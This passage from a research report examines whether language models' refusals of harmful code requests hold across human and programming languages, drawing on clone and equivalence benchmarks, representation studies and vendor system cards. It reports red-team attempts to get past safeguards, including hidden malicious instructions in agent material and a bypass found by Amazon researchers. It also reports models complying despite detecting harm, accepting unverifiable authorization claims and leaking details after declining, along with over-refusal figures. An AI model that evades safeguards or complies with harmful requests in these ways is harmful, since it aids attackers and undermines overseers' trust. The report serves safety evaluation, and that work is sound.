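The labels are a bigger problem. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul explain that human judges looked at one method at a time and decided whether it performed a given task, even as a small part of what it did. Software then paired all the methods that performed the same task and labeled every pair a clone, without any judge comparing the two methods. For copying files, 3,084 methods and six model examples produced 4,772,505 pairs. One of the methods uploads a file to a server, so it counts as a clone of every other method that copies a file for any reason.

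Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined a sample of 406 BigCloneBench pairs with little text in common, the category that makes up about 95% of the collection. They estimate that 93.9% of such pairs don't have the same main function. They also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and estimate that this problem could affect the results of 128. They did not assess the labels for clones with similar text.

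These errors also make CodeBERT's low recall hard to interpret, because a detector should reject many of the supposed clones if most of them do different things. The high score on familiar tasks is just as hard to interpret, because CodeBERT could have learned which methods the benchmark groups together without learning what they do. The drop shows that the high score didn't generalize, but not how well CodeBERT recognizes equivalent code.

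Kitsios and colleagues repeated the test with three trained detectors, including CodeBERT, and a more even mix of tasks. F1 fell by an average of 31 points on new tasks. In the hardest tests, they trained each detector on BigCloneBench and tested it on pairs of answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow, or the reverse. Accuracy was between 49% and 52%, which is no better than guessing. Some F1 scores were still around 65%, but a detector that labeled every pair a clone would score about 67%.

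A different training method helped in some cases. Contrastive learning trains a detector to place clones close together in its internal space and other pairs far apart. For a pair at distance *d*, the penalty during training is:

*L* = *y* × *d*² + (1 − *y*) × max(0, *m* − *d*)²

Here *y* is 1 for clones and 0 for other pairs, and *m* is the distance beyond which non-clones incur no penalty. With *m* = 0.5, the penalty at a distance of 0.4 is 0.16 for two clones and 0.01 for two non-clones. This method raised CodeBERT's accuracy on the Stack Overflow pairs from 49.8% to 84.8%, but raised another detector's only from 51.0% to 51.3%. CodeBERT had apparently learned something useful even from poor labels that the usual training had failed to bring out.

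Kitsios and colleagues also tested three general language models, including GPT-4o, and found an average drop of only 3 points. This figure isn't comparable with the 31 points for the trained detectors, because the language models had no clone training for this test and a "familiar" task only meant that the examples in the prompt came from the same task. Their F1 scores were low in both conditions, between 59% and 70%, but the test pairs came from BigCloneBench, which could mark a correct answer wrong.

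### Testing language models on equivalence

Newer tests avoid vague labels by having models judge whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every valid input. *EquiBench*, the best known, has 2,400 pairs in Python, C, CUDA (a language for graphics chips) and x86-64 assembly (low-level instructions for common processors). Half of the pairs are equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. In the version that Wei, Cao and colleagues published in November 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall accuracy of 19 models, at 82.3%. The best scores in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%.

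*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, shows what the hard categories require. In the C category, the second program omits some of the first program's code, and the model must work out whether that code could ever have affected anything. The programs average 541 lines, and the answer may depend on details such as whether two memory addresses could be the same. In the CUDA category, both programs may multiply a matrix by a vector, but one first copies parts of the vector into memory that many parallel threads share. To recognize the programs as equivalent, a model has to follow reorganized loops and the timing of the threads.

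Models tended to call programs different when they looked different. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized only 27.5% of the equivalent CUDA pairs, compared with 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. It also made the opposite error, calling two programs equivalent even though one was missing a single line that made the threads wait for one another. Models handled renamed variables much better, with a best score of 91.5%.

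The strongest models now rarely fail on short programs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made up to five small changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping "and" for "or". Qwen 3 (235 billion parameters) correctly judged whether the two programs did the same thing in 99.7% of 4,500 pairs. When the prompt neither asked the model to reason first nor included an example, accuracy fell to 88.0% overall and 79.3% for five changes.

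A model can give the correct verdict without understanding how the two programs differ. Mistral Small judged 94.7% of the pairs correctly, but when two programs differed in behavior, it identified the responsible change only 54.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, the best model at identifying the change, did so 97.1% of the time.

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest scores, using pairs of short Java methods that three reviewers had judged and automatic tests had confirmed. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 98.8% of single pairs correctly, and Kimi K3 judged 95.3% correctly. The models were then asked whether two chains of ten methods were equivalent, where each method used the previous one's output. Accuracy fell to 72.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.3% for Kimi K3.

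Nearly all of that decline came from equivalent chains. Both models recognized more than 97% of equivalent single pairs but only about half of equivalent chains. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right about each of ten pairs, it would be right about all ten 74% of the time, so the chains caused difficulty beyond the accumulation of single-pair errors. A model can show that two programs differ by finding one difference, but to show that they are equivalent it has to check everything. The models also had to answer without running the code, which coding agents can normally do.

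### Equivalence across programming languages

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models could recognize equivalent programs, using programs that people had written for programming competitions in C++, Java and Python. Two correct solutions to the same problem counted as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect solution counted as different. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the models.

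| Model | Same language, equivalent | Same language, different | Across languages, equivalent | Across languages, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 88.3% | 82.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 92.7% | 63.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 98.0% | 5.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |

Changing the programming language made almost no difference for o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B. Llama labeled nearly every pair equivalent, so its 99.3% score is not evidence that it can recognize equivalence.

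In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that simple rewrites significantly reduced accuracy, and that comparing programs in different languages reduced it further. They applied automatic changes to existing programs, whereas Sun and colleagues compared separate solutions by different people, which may explain part of the disagreement. The results also differ by model, so neither study supports a general rule about programming languages.

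The difficulty of the problem mattered much more. From the easiest competition problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini recognized fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs that it called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%.

Sun and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged. All three models failed on 24 of them. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, o4-mini judged nine of the 81 pairs correctly. The benchmark's own answers had problems for 17 of the other 72 pairs, so its scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat.

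These tests are also stricter than refusal requires, because a model usually needs to recognize only a program's purpose to refuse. For example, an incorrect program for adding up a list may fail only when the list is empty or contains a very large number. A model that missed this mistake would fail the equivalence test, but it could still recognize that the correct and incorrect programs are both meant to add up a list.

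### A partly shared internal space

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models represent different languages in a shared space. Under their hypothesis, the early layers convert different kinds of input into this space, the middle layers work in it, and the last layers convert the result into the required form. If models instead represented each language entirely separately, a refusal learned in one language would have little reason to carry over to another.

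The team first compared activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. The activations were more alike for a sentence and its translation than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The team then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to find the word closest to them. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its activations from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern, and its intermediate activations for English text were closer to Chinese.

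Code showed a similar pattern. After a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers were closest to the English word "and", although the code required another value. In function calls, the middle layers were closer to the name of the argument's role, such as "end", than to the value that came next.

The shared space also affects what models write. Adding the difference between the English words "good" and "bad" to Llama 3's activations changed the tone of its Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using words from those languages did. In another test, using the words "start" and "end" made Llama 2 give Python's `range` function a start value as well as an end value in up to 67% of 159 cases.

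This evidence covers small pieces of code better than whole programs. Wu and colleagues considered comparing functions with their English descriptions, but found that the two often matched too abstractly and inexactly to produce similar activations. A request for a program and the finished program may therefore produce very different activations, even if a comma in code and the word "and" produce similar ones. The main language tests also used only English, Chinese and Spanish, which have plenty of training text.

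In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran and colleagues (2025) studied several programming languages. With the logit lens, they found English words and programming keywords in the intermediate layers before the expected output became dominant. In Llama 3.1, they found neurons specific to one language for most languages, but not for Java and C#, which overlap heavily with other programming languages. Neurons exclusive to a single programming language were in the top layers, close to the output.

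Similar languages may therefore share the most, and a rare one such as Fortran could overlap less with Python than Java does. *What, Where, and How* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to a particular construct, such as a loop, whatever code surrounds it. It identified 58 testable concepts in Python and 57 in Rust but paired only seven of them across the two languages, so comparisons at this level still cover few concepts.

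### From recognizing equivalence to refusing

A model must recognize the same purpose in different forms to base its refusals on what a request means. Otherwise, it can treat those forms alike only by luck or by refusing nearly everything. A shared space makes this recognition possible, and the equivalence tests show that strong models can do it for short programs.

However, a model could refuse both versions of a request without explicitly comparing them, by recognizing the harm in each one separately. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed the comparison test almost completely, yet it refused most harmful requests in high-resource languages in the 23-language study.

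Recognition is also not sufficient for refusal. In an equivalence test, the prompt tells the model to compare two programs. A user who asks for code gives it nothing to compare, so the model may not use the ability it showed in the test. Even if it recognizes the code's purpose, this may not affect its decision, as in the cases where models seem to detect harm but comply anyway. Kompella and Mahajan found that the components associated with harm overlapped across human languages in a middle layer of Sarvam-30B but much less in the last layer. If programming languages follow the same pattern, the link between recognition and refusal could weaken in the later layers, where Kargaran and colleagues found neurons exclusive to each programming language.

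None of these studies of clones, equivalence or shared representations measured refusal in the same models. The tool-use study that asked models to summarize harmful goals measured both understanding and safety across human languages, but it didn't test whether models recognize equivalent programs. Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B appear in both the equivalence and the refusal research, but on unrelated tasks, so their scores can't show whether failing to recognize equivalent programs causes models to fail to refuse.

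A direct test would use pairs of harmful code requests that differ only in form. Researchers would record whether the model recognizes each pair as equivalent and, in separate conversations, whether it makes the same decision about both requests. The table gives invented results for 200 pairs.

| | Same decision | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognizes the equivalence | 120 | 40 |
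| Model doesn't recognize it | 20 | 20 |

The model makes matching decisions in 75% of the pairs it recognizes as equivalent and 50% of the others, so recognition and consistency are correlated. But 40 of the 60 inconsistent decisions occur despite recognition, and better recognition alone would probably not fix those. The researchers would also need matched harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

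Training a model to recognize equivalent programs could show whether better recognition makes its refusals more consistent. Fang and colleagues trained the small Qwen 3.5 model on harmless equivalence problems, which raised its success rate on single pairs from 76.6% to 96.4%, but they didn't test refusal before and after the training. If refusal became more consistent without any new safety examples, poor recognition was probably part of the problem. If it stayed the same, the problem is more likely to be in how the model goes from recognizing a request to deciding whether to refuse it.

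## How released models and their outside filters perform

Many of the studies so far used small or old models, which researchers can examine and retrain freely. Most people use larger commercial models, whose developers often add an outside filter to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Developers publish test results for these systems in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models.

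Anthropic released its two newest Claude models on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The test results below are for their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic paired in the same way in September 2026. The newest versions may behave somewhat differently.

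OpenAI and Google publish system cards too, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the reporting practices of all three companies. Scores from different cards are hard to compare, so Anthropic's results are a poor guide to other companies' models. Even Anthropic's scores for a single model change from one card to the next, because the company keeps updating its tests.

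### Harmful requests in seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test with harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A second set covers the same areas and languages with prompts that sound sensitive but should be answered. The models received one prompt at a time, with the outside filters off.

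A response counts as harmless if it doesn't help with the requested harm, so the measure includes safe partial answers as well as refusals. The table combines results from all seven languages.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
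| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Developers can add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while over-refusal barely rose. The model could evidently already recognize most of the harmful requests it had been answering, but needed a reminder to refuse them. Companies that build their own products on the model have to write their own system prompts.

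Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than the three older models when tested without a system prompt. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it often declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details, so the gap is not evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse at refusing code requests.

None of the seven languages is low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' definition, so the test leaves out the languages in which other studies found the largest drops in refusal. Pooling the results can also hide differences between the seven. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and Fable 5.1 gave no harmful responses in six of them, its harmful response rate in the other would be 7 × 5.33%, or about 37%.

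The same calculation makes the claude.ai result more reassuring. Seven times 0.47% is 3.3%, so if the languages have equal shares, the rate of harmless responses is at least about 96.7% in every language. The over-refusal rate is zero overall, so it is also zero in each language.

Anthropic's policy experts also read longer conversations and judged the new model about as safe as Mythos 5 in most areas, but somewhat more susceptible to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. This judgment is qualitative and concerns harm in general, but it suggests that wording still influences the decisions of a very capable model.

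### Malicious requests to a coding agent

Anthropic tests harmful code requests separately, in its coding agent, Claude Code. The test has 61 malicious requests, such as writing software that monitors people without their consent, and 61 permitted ones, such as analyzing the results of an authorized security test. Each model received every request ten times, again without the outside filters but with Claude Code's usual system prompt.

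| Model | Malicious requests refused | Success on permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |

Even if every failure on a permitted request was a refusal, Mythos 5.1's selectivity would still be almost 89 points. It also refused far more often than the older models did on the public malicious-code test sets, though the requests differed.

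The test is small, with only 61 malicious requests, each run ten times. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs. If it tended to make the same decision each time it received a request, about six requests could account for all of those failures, and replacing a few requests could change the refusal rate by several points. The 0.4-point difference between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 is therefore negligible. Opus 5's lower refusal rate is equivalent to failing to refuse about four more requests.

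Opus 5 did better in a test where models control a computer through its screen or command line. It refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks, while Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. Opus 5 was the most likely to refuse these tasks even though it was the least likely to refuse malicious coding requests, so a good record on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The two tests also cover different harms, which could partly explain the reversal.

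Anthropic's description of the coding test doesn't mention other human languages, encodings or a comparison of programming languages. The 90.3% is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how much refusal weakens when the form of a request changes. In another part of the safety testing, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify, which matters for dual-use requests.

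### What an outside filter does

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has two stages. First, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on the results of both stages.

When the filter blocks a request in most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over and may answer the request instead of refusing it. Users receive a notice of the switch, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The filter is meant to keep people from using the stronger model's additional abilities. It fired consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them.

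The filter blocks activities that Anthropic thinks help attackers more than defenders, including some dual-use ones. For example, it allows users to search for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source code. Anthropic accepts that the filter will also block some people who have good reasons to examine a compiled program.

In one test, Anthropic hid malicious instructions in the material that Fable 5.1 worked with as an agent. The filter sent about half of the coding runs to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than 10% of the runs with other tools. The material was malicious by design, so these blocks weren't necessarily errors. But outside testers of such a system may be measuring two models at once, and a refusal could come from either.

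### Missed requests and false alarms

Fable 5.1's filter got the top score on Anthropic's collection of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, so the collection can no longer reveal weaknesses. The filter blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's filter did, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

False alarms have led Anthropic to relax its filters before. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to block dual-use work such as virology.

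As with refusals, most of an accurate filter's flags will be wrong if harmful requests are rare. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is:

*c* = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 9% of its flags (99 of 1,098) are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At 1%, a programmer who sends 100 harmless requests a day could expect about one block a day.

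A second stage helps because harmful requests make up a larger share of what reaches it. In the invented example below, the first stage passes 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones to the second, which has the same error rates as the single filter above.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the first stage | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
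| Blocked by the second stage | 98 | 50 | 66% |

About two thirds of the blocks are now correct, but the filter misses one more harmful request. The slower second stage also reads only about 5% of the traffic. But the calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Ordinary security work resembles an attack, so if the first stage wrongly flags a harmless request, the second is probably more likely than usual to flag it too.

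### Whether the filter and the model miss the same requests

How much a filter adds depends on whether it catches the requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model fails to refuse 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and a filter misses 50 of the same 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, about 5 requests get past both. If the filter misses only requests that the model also fails to refuse, all 50 get past both.

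There are good reasons to expect a filter to be somewhat independent of the model. Developers can train the filter on different examples from those used to train the model. Anthropic trained its cybersecurity filter on harmful exchanges, variations of them, and attacks that other models had generated. A filter can also check both the request and the answer. A Python program looks much the same whether the user asked for it in English or Yoruba, so the answer may be in a familiar form even when the request isn't.

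However, the first stage of Anthropic's filter reads the model's activations, so it could miss some of the same harmful requests as the model. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower harmfulness scores on average. If the probe's scores fell in a similar way, some requests would score too low to reach the second stage. The risk may be smaller because the probe only has to detect that a request concerns cybersecurity, which is probably easier than detecting that it is harmful. Anthropic's card describes the filter's coverage in aggregate, without results by language, so it doesn't settle the question.

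Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had several outside companies try to get past its safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone (an exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw). In four sessions, it did get one with the help of a less capable model. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects, and got something useful on two of the dual-use subjects. These results suggest that the safeguards are hard to defeat, but Anthropic doesn't report which languages the testers used.

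In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Poireault reports that Anthropic's retrained filter blocked it in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Developers can therefore repair a weakness quickly once they know about it. The 99% figure is for a technique the filter was retrained to block, so it doesn't indicate how well the filter handles techniques that nobody has reported.

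### Joint tests in ten languages

Government AI institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada jointly tested a wider range of languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They tested two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

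The English test set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. None of these categories is harmful code. The exercise complements Anthropic's tests by covering lower-resource languages, but it doesn't fill the gap between them because it uses older models and covers other kinds of harm.

Human raters counted a response as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. The acceptable rate averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report doesn't identify which model got which score. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, within about 10 to 15% of the English result. This gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, so it wasn't limited to lower-resource languages.

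The gap depended on the kind of harm. The models were weakest overall against attempts to override instructions, especially outside English. In this category, acceptability fell to about 50% in some languages for at least one model. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. A general ranking of languages by safety would not show these differences between categories. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a category, so the model can matter as much as the language.

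These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because some of the prompts were harmless, and an irrelevant answer could count as unacceptable even if it was safe. Raters found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, so some of the gap may reflect poor language ability rather than weak refusal.

In Cantonese, the models gave unacceptable answers about as often as in English, but not always to the same requests. Most of these mismatches came from differences in content rather than inconsistent ratings. The Cantonese test used only part of the prompt set. The institutes ran most tests once, so some mismatches could be ordinary variation between runs.

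Translation can also change whether a model should refuse a request, even when it preserves the meaning of every sentence. The Canadian team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. In that setting, some requests that were meant to be malicious no longer were.

The exercise also tested whether a language model could replace the human raters. The model judge disagreed with them on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Its most common error was to accept harmful information because the response began with a warning. A judge whose error rate varies by language can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one, and the disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gap between English and the other languages. Vij and colleagues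 used the human ratings for their results, though most languages had only a few raters.

When refusing in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct no, which would seem impolite. They might instead advise against the plan or offer a legal alternative. A search for translations of "I can't help with that" would miss many of these refusals.

Later work has moved closer to harmful code. The network's third exercise tested agents and included a cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Developers have also begun to consider language when testing for serious cyber risks. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the ten-language exercise and acknowledges that safety training can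 work less well outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.
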